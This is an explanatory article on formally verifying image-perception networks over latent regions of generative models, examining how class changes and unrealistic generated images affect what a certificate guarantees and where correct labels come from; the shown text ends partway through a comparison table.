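# Correct labels and realistic images inside latent regions certified for perception networks

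## What a certificate over a latent region states

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. If it finds a proof, that proof is called a certificate. Much of the interest in verification concerns perception networks, which take an image and return a class, such as the meaning of a road sign, or a measured quantity, such as the distance to the car in front.

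Nobody has a formula for all the photographs of a given road sign, so since about 2019 several groups have used a generative model instead. This is a second network, trained on example images, that turns a short list of numbers into a new image. The verifier then proves a property of the perception network for every image the model makes when those numbers range over some region, called a latent region. Even if the proof is correct, the guaranteed output may be wrong for some of these images, and some may be pictures that no camera would ever take.

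### The composed network

The perception network f receives an image x as a list of pixel values. A generator G is a trained network that takes a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and returns an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all latent vectors that G accepts.

Most generators in this literature come from generative adversarial networks (GANs) or autoencoders. In a GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which serves as G, rebuilds the image from it. The encoder also gives any real photograph x a position e(x) in the latent space.

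Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the next step as simple rewiring, in which the output of G becomes the input of f. The composed network f(G(z)) takes a latent vector and returns a class. An ordinary verifier can work on it as on any other network.

The gain is clearest in an aircraft example. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that estimates, from a wing camera's picture of the runway, how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. Each picture is greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels, so the network's input is 128 numbers. The paper's generator produces such pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's position and heading, and two latent variables for everything else, such as how visible the dashes of the centre line are. Giving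 a range for each of these four numbers is much easier than describing a set of 128-pixel pictures directly.

Networks of this kind are now standard test cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the taxiing network among the benchmarks of the field's annual contest, along with networks that join a road-scene generator to a distance estimator. The road-scene networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

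In a simple example, a classifier labels round signs that carry one straight white arrow as "ahead" or "turn right". The generator has one latent for rotation, r, in degrees clockwise from upright, and one for lighting, l, from 0 (no light at all) to 1 (full daylight). So z = (10, 0.8) gives a sign tilted slightly to the right on a fairly bright day. An arrow within 45 degrees of upright means "ahead", and one turned further clockwise means "turn right". The 45-degree threshold is invented, and real latent variables seldom have units or such clear meanings, but anyone can work out the correct answer in this example by hand.

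### How a verifier covers a whole set

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin of class y is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin is positive at every point of a set, the network returns y everywhere in the set. A verifier therefore looks for a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole set.

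The crudest way to get a certificate is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer. Suppose a toy network has one input z between −1 and 1, two inner units a = max(z, 0) and b = max(−z, 0), and a margin of 1.5 − a − b. Each unit can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. The true minimum is 0.5, because a and b are never both positive, but interval arithmetic ignores that connection. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. On the right half, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. On the left half, a is 0 and the same bound holds. The margin is therefore positive on the whole range.

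Cutting the set and bounding each piece is called branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the strongest tools in the 2026 competition combine it with bounds made of sloping lines, which are tighter than plain intervals, and run the whole procedure on graphics processors. A tool can end with a proof, with a counterexample (a point of the set at which the property fails), or with no answer if it runs out of time. The bounds always enclose everything the network can produce and more, so a successful proof is trustworthy, but a failed attempt at one is not a sign of a fault in the network.

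Generators make bounding harder because the images they produce form a curved, folded set. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, give the example of a head turning from one side to the other. Any convex set that contains both end images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a meaningless double exposure. Their tool instead follows the path through the layers as a chain of short line segments, merging segments into boxes only when the chain grows too long.

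Testing many points in a region, unlike certifying it, does not rule out errors between those points. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) give the example of rotation, where a million angles tested between 0 and 90 degrees are still 0.00009 degrees apart. So thin a gap may hardly matter for a single angle, but a box in a latent space of only 32 coordinates has more than four billion corners, and no test covers them all.

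More sophisticated searches that climb towards an error can also miss one in a set that contains it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points close to ordinary inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. The networks contain 206 planted errors that strong searches could not find. Because the training hid these errors on purpose, the result does not show how common such errors are in ordinary networks.

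The same benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. The competition's tally for its main track lists 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, as incorrect or missing the required counterexample. Developers can fix these faults, but the difficulties specific to latent regions would remain even if the software were perfect.

### Why the regions moved out of pixel space

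Most verification of image networks has used a much simpler set, the pixel-noise ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε. In several image benchmarks of the 2026 competition, ε lies between 1/255 and 8/255, which is one to eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The ball is easy to define, and every image in it is a slightly noisy copy of the same photograph.

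Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* that turning a face five degrees to the left can change its pixel values by more than training methods for pixel-noise guarantees can cover at reasonable accuracy. A pixel-space ball wide enough to include the turned face would also include an enormous number of images that don't depict anything.

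Some changes have a formula. Mohapatra and colleagues write shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and also rotation, as extra layers in front of the network, so that the verifier can check a range of angles instead of a range of pixel values. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, describe such changes as manageable compared with perceptual ones, such as a lying dog standing up, for which nobody has an explicit mathematical expression. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, argue that changes in an object's pose, the camera's viewpoint and occlusion, where something blocks part of the view, also lack such an expression.

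The border between changes that can be written down mathematically and those that can't is less sharp than these lists suggest. Mohapatra and colleagues describe a square patch covering part of a picture with three numbers. One competition benchmark handles changes of viewpoint by projecting a dense three-dimensional map of a room, though for camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A hedge in front of a sign, or a van seen from an unusual side, has no such description. Katz and colleagues note that writing down the plausible inputs of the taxiing network would require defining in pixels every image that looks like a runway. A generator learns an approximation of that set from examples, and a region of its latent space is as easy to write down as a pixel-noise ball.

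### The invariance specification and three shapes of region

Let Z be a region of the latent space. The commonest property that people verify over it is the invariance specification:

for every z in Z, f(G(z)) = y

A certificate over a latent region Z states that the perception network assigns the label y to every image the generator makes from a latent vector in Z. For the arrow signs, it might state that the classifier outputs "ahead" for every rotation between −10 and 30 degrees and every lighting between 0.4 and 1. If the network returns a measurement, the certificate instead states that its output stays within a tolerance of one fixed value. Whoever writes the specification sets y as a constant, normally by copying it from a labelled photograph whose encoding lies in Z.

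Hanspal and Lomuscio name three ways to choose the region. One is a *segment* joining the encodings of two photographs, x₁ and x₂, which consists of the points e(x₁) + α(e(x₂) − e(x₁)), with α running from 0 to 1. Mirman and colleagues use a segment for their turning head. They encode a portrait and its mirror image, and check whether a baldness classifier gives the same answer along the whole segment. The method relies on the points between the two encodings representing the poses in between, which depends on how the autoencoder has arranged its latent space.

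An *axis* region starts from a single photograph and varies one or a few coordinates that training has tied to named attributes such as viewing angle. Each of these coordinates may move by up to ε in either direction, within limits that contain most of the data, while the others stay fixed. The face-angle checks of Bharadhwaj and colleagues have this form. In their example, an eyeglasses detector must give the same answer while the face stays within 30 degrees of frontal.

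The third shape is a *box* around one encoded photograph (Hanspal and Lomuscio call it "Region"). Each coordinate can vary independently by up to ε, and nobody chooses which attributes vary. The box is meant to include the image's common variations, on the assumption that a well-ordered latent space keeps them close to the image.

The arrow sign shows how the three kinds of region differ. A segment from (0, 1) to (40, 0.3) tilts the sign as daylight fades, so it contains no sign tilted by 40 degrees in full sun. An axis region could cover tilts from −30 to 30 degrees at a fixed lighting of 0.8. The box in the instance above extends 20 degrees and 0.3 units of light on either side of (10, 0.7) and contains every combination of tilt and lighting in those ranges.

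Latent regions can have other shapes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, uses convex polytopes, which have flat faces. Not every method passes the region through the generator. Hanspal and Lomuscio verify only the later layers of the perception network, joined to an inverted encoding layer, and use their decoder to display counterexamples. They treat verifying the full chain f(G(z)) as the older approach, and one that takes more computation. The choice of approach affects how much computation a proof takes and which reconstruction errors can make the proof misleading, but either way someone has to choose Z and y.

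### The label oracle and two premises

The invariance specification has terms for a network, a generator, a region and a constant, but none for the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) supply one for pixel noise in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They assume a labelling oracle, O, that assigns every possible image its true label, or a special value, here called "no label", if it has none. For handwritten digits, the oracle stands for people who label each image as a digit or as garbage. For the arrow signs, O(G(z)) is "ahead" when the arrow is within 45 degrees of upright and "turn right" when it has turned further clockwise, as long as there is enough light to see it. At l = 0 the picture is black and O returns "no label".

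With the oracle in hand one can write down what the user of a certificate would like to conclude, namely that f(G(z)) = O(G(z)) for every z in Z: the network is right about every image from the region. The verifier delivers only f(G(z)) = y. The step from one to the other needs a premise,

O(G(z)) = y for every z in Z,

and no verifier checks it, because O is not among its inputs. Nor could anyone easily add it. A person who had O as a formula would install O in the car and throw f away. Work on pixel noise rests on the same assumption, that every image in the ball keeps the label of the photograph at its centre. There the ball is usually so small that few people question it, although Tramèr and colleagues show that it can fail even there. A latent region exists in order to contain large visible changes, so the assumption has much more to carry.

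The other premise is that G(z) is an image the deployed system's camera might actually return. Without it, a certificate may cover images that never occur, and a counterexample may be an image that doesn't matter in practice. Fijalkow and Gupta list as assumptions that their generators produce varied images and almost only realistic ones. Hanspal and Lomuscio similarly acknowledge that a latent set can be loose, meaning that it includes points outside the intended variation, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. The region may also omit variations that do occur, so Katz and colleagues measure how close their generator can come to each of its training images.

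Both premises are easy to check for the arrow signs. In the box from −10 to 30 degrees, with lighting from 0.4 to 1, every arrow means "ahead" and every sign is visible. If the rotation range is extended to 60 degrees, the first premise fails for every arrow past 45, because the specification still requires "ahead" for all of them.

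## What class changes and unrealistic images do to a certificate

Suppose someone runs the verifier on a region stretched to cover rotations from 0 to 60 degrees, with every sign well lit. The label "ahead" is wrong on a quarter of that range, so a proof that the classifier outputs "ahead" throughout the region also shows that it is wrong on that entire quarter.

A classifier that correctly switches to "turn right" at exactly 45 degrees cannot pass verification, because the verifier will return a counterexample such as a sign turned by 52 degrees. A classifier that switches only at 70 degrees passes, and so does one that outputs "ahead" for every image.

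Signs within a quarter of the rotation range need not make up a quarter of the signs on the road. If most signs stand close to upright, an arrow at 50 degrees might not appear for months, but the certified classifier will misclassify it when it does.

### Three kinds of image and two verdicts

The images in a latent region fall into three groups. Some could come from the camera and have the label y that the specification names. Class changes could also come from the camera, but their correct label is different. The rest have no label or would never come from a camera. The table has a row for each group and a column for each definite verdict a verifier can give, a proof or a counterexample. A proof applies to all three groups, while a counterexample is a single image and belongs to only one.

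| Images in the region | Proof found: the output is y on all of them | Counterexample found: the output is not y on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Can occur, correct label is y | Right every time | A real error |
| Can occur, another label is correct | Wrong every time | Possibly the right answer to a changed class |
| No label, or never occur | No effect on use if they never occur | A false alarm that blocks the proof |

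The left-hand column follows because a certificate that holds for every member of a set also holds for every member of any smaller set inside it. Let R be the set of latent vectors in Z whose images the deployed camera could return. If f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z, then f(G(z)) = y for every z in R, because every member of R is also in Z. This step doesn't require knowing which vectors belong to R. Z may therefore include vectors that produce signs with melted edges or arrows floating in the sky without weakening the guarantee about real signs.

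Class changes can make a certificate guarantee errors. Let C be the set of vectors in Z whose images have a correct label other than y. The certificate proves that the network outputs y on all of C, where y is wrong. So if any vector lies in both C and R, the network is certain to make a mistake on an image that the camera could return. Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance adversarial example when its correct label has changed but the network's answer has not. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, the answer changes but the correct label doesn't. Verifiers look for the familiar kind, and a successful invariance proof rules it out over the whole region. The proof doesn't rule out invariance adversarial examples, and it guarantees that they exist if C has any members.

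A certified region can include images that have no correct label but do occur in practice. If the lighting range of the arrow signs went down to zero, the region would contain a completely black image, which a camera in an unlit tunnel may well produce. The certificate would then guarantee that the classifier outputs "ahead" for an image that shows no sign. This is a problem if the car treats every output as a reading of a sign, but not if it ignores the classifier in the dark.

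### Sorting counterexamples

A failed proof over Z doesn't show that the network fails on real images, because the counterexample may lie outside R. Any counterexample is either a real error, a correct answer to an image whose class has changed, or a response to a meaningless image. A verifier cannot tell these apart without the label oracle O. Somebody has to look at the image and decide, which is the kind of labelling the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

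Checking one image takes little effort, but dismissing a counterexample leaves the property unproved. The engineer has to shrink the region, change the specification or start excluding images, and then run the verifier again. Dismissal can also hide a real error. Suppose a classifier switches to "turn right" too early, at 40 degrees instead of 45. Over the range from 0 to 60 degrees, its answers are wrong between 40 and 45, while those between 45 and 60 are correct but still violate the specification. A verifier usually stops at the first failure it finds. If that is a sign at 52 degrees, the engineer rightly dismisses it and may never see the error at 42.

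When an unrealistic image blocks a proof, someone sees it and can easily tell that it is unrealistic. A successful proof returns no image, so its output does not show whether the class changed inside the certified region.

Hanspal and Lomuscio do sort their counterexamples, though for a different purpose. They verify only the network's later layers, so a failure there might not be a failure of the whole network on an actual image. They decode each counterexample into a picture and call it valid if the full network fails on that picture too. On 100 segment queries per dataset, the valid share was 34% for faces, 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. A short local search from the invalid counterexamples raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%. This is a useful check on the decoder, but a counterexample counts as valid whenever the network changes its answer on the picture, even if the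 correct answer has changed too.

There is a hint of this in the same paper. For many inputs, the network passed verification over almost the whole range of the coordinates that training had tied to an attribute, such as pose, but only for much smaller steps along other coordinates. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded samples along these other coordinates, the object's class changed on some of them. At least some of the failures may therefore have been correct responses to a different object.

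Another approach is to keep meaningless pictures out of the region. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) use a flow model, an invertible generator that also gives a probability density for each image. The density lets them restrict the verifier to the most typical images. They tested a small digit classifier on pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. They checked that whenever the classifier outputs a given digit, such as 7, its score for that digit is higher than the others by a set amount. The solver's counterexamples were noise when it could use any greyscale picture, but looked like a 7 and an 8 when it could use only the most typical 1% under the flow model.

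This removes much of the bottom row of the table. The remaining cases are still unsettled, because a low score on a badly drawn 7 might be reasonable. Abu Zaid and colleagues also found that changing the required score could produce less typical images even when the region stayed the same. A solver returns any input that violates the property, so if ordinary images satisfy it, the failures come from the edge of the region.

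One could also give the verifier a substitute for the oracle. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, complain that counterexamples are often out of distribution and "of little value". They propose training a second network to recognise, for example, stop signs, and specifying that the driving network must brake whenever the second network detects one. A class change no longer violates this specification automatically, because the required answer changes with the second network's output. But a counterexample is now a disagreement between two networks, and either could be wrong. If both make the same mistake, the verifier can still prove the specification. Xie and colleagues advise training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, which should make shared mistakes rarer. Determining the correct label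 is still no easier for the second network than for the first.

### What over-wide image sets cost

Unrealistic images can prevent a proof from succeeding, though they can't invalidate one. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured this effect for controllers that act directly on camera images. They replaced the camera with one of two generators. The first is a conditional GAN that takes the physical state of the system (such as the distance to the car ahead) and two free latent numbers, so it can make many images for one state. The second is a decoder that takes only the state and makes exactly one image for it. Since the GAN's two latent numbers have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which values correspond to real conditions, and the verifier has to cover the whole range used in training.

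For each set of starting states, the verifier computed a reachable tube, which contains every state the simulated system could be in at each time step. From the tube it derived upper and lower bounds on a safety score, which is negative when the property fails. For a braking car, the score is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance to the stationary vehicle ahead, and 3.5 minus the final distance. So the car has to avoid a collision and stop reasonably close to the vehicle. If zero lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive.

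The comparison covered four systems: three standard control exercises (balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pendulum) and braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each generator went through the same verifier, over 20 time steps, from the same ten boxes of starting states.

| System | Width of score interval, GAN | Width of score interval, state-only decoder | Ratio | Ratio of tube areas |
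|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.963 | 0.014 | 69 | 637 |
| Car on a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The widths are averages over the ten boxes. They measure the verifier's bounds on the safety score, not the range of braking or steering commands or how widely the systems actually spread out. For the pendulum, simulated runs with the GAN deviated from the real ones by 0.13% of the state range, compared with 0.08% for the decoder. Both deviations are tiny, but the GAN's score interval was almost twice as wide as the decoder's. It was also as wide as the interval that plain interval arithmetic gave for the decoder, and that method certified no part of the pendulum's starting set. The GAN's bounds had probably reached a ceiling, in which case the ratio of 1.9 understates the difference.

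The free latents may not account for all of this. Geng and colleagues trained the decoder differently from the GAN, and its images were closer to the camera's on all four systems. They also tried the decoder without a training term that rewards images for leading the controller to the same action as the real ones. The score interval for the pole on a cart was still only 0.015, so that term explains hardly any of the gap. The large ratio there seems to come mainly from replacing the GAN, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the latents from the effect of the different training.

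Geng and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a set of starting states can stay undecided. A *mixed* set contains both states that satisfy the property and states that violate it, so no proof can cover the whole set. In a *loose* set, the states either all satisfy the property or all violate it, but the bounds are too wide to show which. A better verifier or more computing time helps only with a loose set.

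*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows how much a better verification procedure can help. On another braking benchmark, which used a GAN as the camera, an earlier verifier had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues kept the same GAN, improved the procedure and decided every cell. All but one of the 3,868 cells turned out to be safe in the simulated system, so the earlier verifier had left nearly all of them undecided because its bounds were too loose. Proving them safe took about 1,030 hours on a fast graphics processor, while the 2,669 cells that the earlier verifier had already proved took under 10 hours.

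Removing the latents reduces computation, but a decoder that makes one image per state has, as Akinwande and colleagues put it, "no variation to bound". Real photographs taken from the same distance can differ in light and weather, and a proof over a single image per distance does not cover these differences. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may struggle with large changes in lighting. Akinwande and colleagues instead train a generator whose few latents are physical quantities with known ranges, so each box of latents represents a range of physical conditions.

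Even this region includes unrealistic cases. In training, the conditions stay fixed during each drive, but the verifier lets them change independently at every step, which is twenty times a second in the braking benchmark. The proof therefore also covers drives in which the weather changes that often. By the subset argument, these extra cases don't weaken a successful proof, but they do make success harder. In both papers, the guarantee covers only the simulated system, and its value for a real car depends on how well the generator matches the camera.

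### Two objections

A guaranteed error on class-changed images would be harmless if such images never occurred in practice, and they would then belong in the bottom row of the table. That assumption is somewhat plausible for pixel noise. Tramèr and colleagues grant that unnatural inputs, such as adversarial examples, might never arise in natural data, and a handwritten 3 that someone has retouched pixel by pixel into a 5 is unusual.

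This reply is harder to defend for latent regions. People use them because they contain large, natural-looking changes, and a generator trained on signs of both classes has learned to draw both. The sign at 52 degrees, for example, is an ordinary "turn right" sign. The reply works better for a generator trained only on "ahead" signs, since its stranger outputs may be pictures that no camera returns, but one has to check this for each generator. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that training and test data are often a cleaned-up subset of what occurs in nature, so an image's absence from the dataset is weak evidence that it never occurs. People prove properties over a whole region to cover rare conditions that a test set misses, so it would be inconsistent to ignore an image that makes the guarantee wrong on the grounds that it is rare.

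Another objection is that including too much is always safe, and safety verification tools do deliberately compute sets larger than the true ones. The objection is correct in the braking example, because the requirement that the car doesn't hit anything is right whatever image the generator produces. An extra image gives the controller one more chance to fail, so it can make the proof harder but not wrong.

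An invariance specification requires the classifier to give the same answer for every image in the region. If a region labeled "ahead" is widened to include an arrow at 52 degrees, the specification wrongly requires the classifier to call that arrow "ahead". Enlarging the region is safe only if the requirement is correct for every image added. Requiring too much of the classifier on impossible images does no harm, but requiring the old label after the class has changed does. Widening a latent box tends to add both kinds of image.

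### Networks trained to satisfy the specification

Developers can also train networks to meet a specification, instead of only checking fixed networks against it. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite several groups that use generated images in training to make networks more robust, and methods for training against pixel noise are well established. If the training region contains class changes, training on it pushes the network towards the errors described above. For the arrow signs, training for "ahead" from 0 to 60 degrees pushes the switching point from 45 degrees towards 60, and only labelled photographs of signs between 45 and 60 degrees counteract this.

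Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect for pixel noise on handwritten digits. They altered test digits within a noise limit until people read some of them as different digits, then checked how often various networks agreed with people's new readings. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with no special training agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose readings had changed. A network trained to resist noise of that size agreed on none. People's readings changed on only about a fifth of the 100 altered digits, so these percentages come from about 20 images. Still, networks trained to resist larger noise consistently agreed less with people. One network had a mathematical proof of its resistance, but people disagreed with many of its guaranteed answers.

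All the networks agreed with human labels on 99% of unaltered digits, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was made. Its digits are centred and straightened, so some features predict the label much better in the dataset than they would in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 there, and moderate noise hardly changes it. A network can rely on such a feature, resist large amounts of noise and score well on the test set while ignoring the strokes that define an 8.

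Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks give up some of these shortcuts, so they agreed with people more often on the altered digits. When the training noise was large, though, they still did worse than the network with no special training. The effect may be smaller or larger in latent regions than with pixel noise, but the danger is of the same kind. If a developer trains a network on a region that contains class changes and then certifies it over the same region, the proof will be easier to get, and the test score may not drop.

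## What fixes the correct label of a generated image

Somebody can usually check what a photograph shows, because the photographer was there and the object may still be there. A generated image has no photographed object to check, so its correct label, O(G(z)), has to come from somewhere else. A program can produce any number of test images without producing their expected labels, which Riccio and Tonella (2022) call the oracle problem in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

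People take the correct label of a generated image from one of five sources: the label of the photograph the image started from, the class requested from the generator, the scene description inside a rendering program, the agreement of human judges, or the most probable class under a known probability distribution. All five normally agree on an upright "ahead" sign in daylight. They disagree near the edge of a class, and a wide latent region can contain many such images.

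### The starting photograph and the requested class

The easiest method is to copy the starting photograph's label, as people usually do in invariance specifications. Riccio and Tonella describe the same practice in tools that generate test images. These tools slightly change an image with a known label, on the assumption that the label stays correct.

This *inherited label* needs only one labelled photograph. It is certain to be correct only at that photograph's encoding, and only if the decoder reconstructs the photograph faithfully. Elsewhere it is an assumption, and a supposedly small latent change can be large. Sinvad, one of the tools that Riccio and Tonella studied, adds a random number from the standard normal distribution to one latent coordinate. Training such autoencoders pushes the encodings of the whole dataset towards roughly that same distribution, so an ordinary step can cross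 much of the coordinate's range over all classes.

Fijalkow and Gupta take the correct label from the generator rather than from a starting photograph. They assume a separate generator G_c for each class c, so that one GAN generates only 8s, for example, and they require f(G_c(z)) = c with probability at least 1 − δ for a random z. A single generator that takes the class as an extra input serves the same purpose. The *requested label* depends only on the choice of class, so it doesn't become less reliable as z moves away from any particular point.

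Using the requested class as the label requires labelled training data and a generator that reliably produces the requested class. The label exactly records the request, but the image may show something else. Five people judged 100 of Fijalkow and Gupta's generated digits and correctly identified 96. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), a separate classifier found the requested digit in 97.30% of generated images and labelled one requested 9 as a 1. Some of those mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes.

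Fijalkow and Gupta's δ allows for a few bad images, but a certificate over a latent region does not, because it covers every z in the region, including any for which the generator produces the wrong thing. Generators that take a physical quantity, such as the distance to a car, have the same weakness, but the label is then off by a few metres or centimetres instead of being the wrong word.

### The renderer's record

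A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. The label is part of the description or follows from it by a rule, such as the 45-degree threshold for the arrow signs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built the FONTS dataset this way in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Their program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. The program sets all of these values, so nobody has to estimate the letter or the angle from the image.

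The drawback is that somebody has to model everything that matters, which is easy for letters and hard for a hedge in front of a sign. The record also describes the scene exactly even when the picture no longer shows it, so the record for an arrow sign may still be "ahead" when the picture is black.

FONTS probably contains a less obvious example. It rotates letters by up to a quarter turn in either direction, and it includes both capital H and capital I. An H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. The recorded label for such an image correctly names the letter the program drew, but a reader who sees only the picture would name the other letter.

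### Agreement among people

For their altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues counted the label as changed only if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new one. An altered 3 that half the judges read as a 5 and half as a 3 would not count as changed, although it is no longer clearly a 3. A different threshold would move the border between changed and unchanged labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recorded people's doubts in more detail in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collecting about six judgements per image from 480 people. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and an image counted as a non-digit for anyone who answered "no" to all ten. Some images came from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Others were blends from an earlier dataset, in which an autoencoder had decoded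 mixtures of the latent vectors of two different digits and a classifier had supplied the labels.

| | Handwritten digits | Blends of two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which people disagreed to some extent | 39.63% | 80.52% |
| Images whose most common human label differed from the recorded one | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of participants unsure about at least one digit | 14.2% | 41.8% |

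The blends were selected to cover a range of ambiguity, so the mismatch rate of one third probably doesn't carry over to ordinary latent regions. The classifier's labels were also drawn at random from its class probabilities, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a classifier is a poor substitute for people on ambiguous images, where an oracle would be most useful.

A classifier's uncertainty isn't a reliable guide to where a class ends, because whether an image is ambiguous depends on the task, not on the network's decision boundary. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, took the 300 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out, looked through them and found only 18 that they considered possibly ambiguous. The rest included unreadable scrawls and clear digits that the classifier handled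 badly. In *Bayes-TrEx* (2020), people could readily classify some autoencoder images that a classifier scored almost equally for two classes.

When a task is defined by how people read an image, their agreement settles the correct label. For most purposes, a handwritten digit is a 7 if readers take it for a 7. Weiss and colleagues similarly equate true and human ambiguity in simple domains that people know perfectly. Outside such domains, people can agree and be wrong. They can also disagree, and earlier research cited in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2022) found that people gave different labels even to pictures of cats and dogs. People can judge only finitely many images, while a certificate covers infinitely many.

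### The most probable class

Stutz and colleagues tie the label to probability. They were interested in adversarial examples that stay among natural-looking images, and they needed to exclude changes that turn a 5 into a real 6. Let p(y | x) be the probability that an image x belongs to class y under the distribution that the data came from. Their definition counts an altered image x′ as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong while

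p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′.

If another class has become more probable than the original, the true label has changed and the classifier's new answer may be correct. Stutz and colleagues use this point to dispute a well-known theoretical argument that networks cannot be both accurate and robust. They point out that the argument's toy dataset lets an attacker change the true label, so some of the attacks are not adversarial examples.

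The definition refers to the true distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. In practice, Stutz and colleagues trained one generator per class and assumed that each generator's images belonged to its class, so the correct label is again the requested one. They note that the generated images don't always lie among natural images, and give a misshapen "A" as an example.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses normalizing flows, the kind of generator that VeriFlow uses, to construct a distribution in place of the missing one. An image's density under a flow is its latent vector's density under a Gaussian, multiplied by the factor by which the map from image to latent vector stretches or squeezes volume at that point.

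Khorasani and colleagues train one flow per class, freeze the flows and treat them as the complete description of an artificial world. Each flow gives p(x | y), the density of an image x within class y. If π_y is the share of class y in that world, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each class:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) π_y / Σ p(x | y′) π_y′

where the sum runs over all classes y′. They applied the method to AFHQ, about 15,000 pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, and to ImageNet-64, a large photograph collection shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

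The exact probabilities make it possible to compute the Bayes error, the share of images on which even the best possible classifier is wrong. It was 0.23% for the AFHQ world and 4.031% for the ImageNet-64 world. The best classifier can be wrong because the score compares its answer with the flow that generated the image. If the cat flow generates an animal that is more probable under the dog flow, the best guess is "dog" but the recorded label is "cat". The Bayes error is therefore also the rate at which the requested label and the most probable class disagree when both are exact.

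These labels are correct in the model's world, which Khorasani and colleagues describe as "a synthetic world, not nature". Real cats and dogs influence that world only through the training of the flows. The two percentages do not estimate human error or how much the classes overlap in nature. The generated animals were also smoother than real ones, with 56–69% as much variation in fine texture.

The correct label also depends on the class shares, which Khorasani and colleagues normally set equal. Suppose a blurry face has a density of 3 under the dog flow, 2 under the cat flow and almost zero under the third. With equal shares, "dog" is the most probable class, at 60%. If the real camera photographs three cats for every dog, the weights become 0.75 for "dog" and 1.5 for "cat", so the correct label for the same image changes to "cat", at 67%.

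Bayes' rule also always divides 100% of the probability among the listed classes, so the three animal flows would yield a most probable animal even for a picture of a car. One could return "no label" whenever the total density is low, but somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

The generators that most latent-region certificates use also don't provide these probabilities directly. A flow needs as many latent numbers as the image has values, which is 12,288 for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. A decoder with four inputs produces a set of images with at most four dimensions, so its output has no density in pixel space. A separate set of flows could evaluate the decoder's images, but those images may lie in regions where the flows saw no training data.

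### Where the five sources disagree

Four cases show how the sources differ. In the first, a generator gradually turns a 6 upside down. In the second, the image lies halfway along a latent segment from a photograph of a chair to one of a table. In the third, a network has to decide whether the person in a generated face image is under 18. In the fourth, an object points straight at the camera.

| Source of the label | Upside-down 6 | Chair halfway to a table | Face near 18 | Object seen end-on |
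|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 6 | Depends on which end counts as the start | Age of the person photographed | Object's name |
| Requested class | 6 | Undefined for a half-and-half request | Requested age group | Object's name |
| Renderer's record | 6, turned by 180° | Dimensions, but no name without a rule | Whatever age its designer entered | Object's name |
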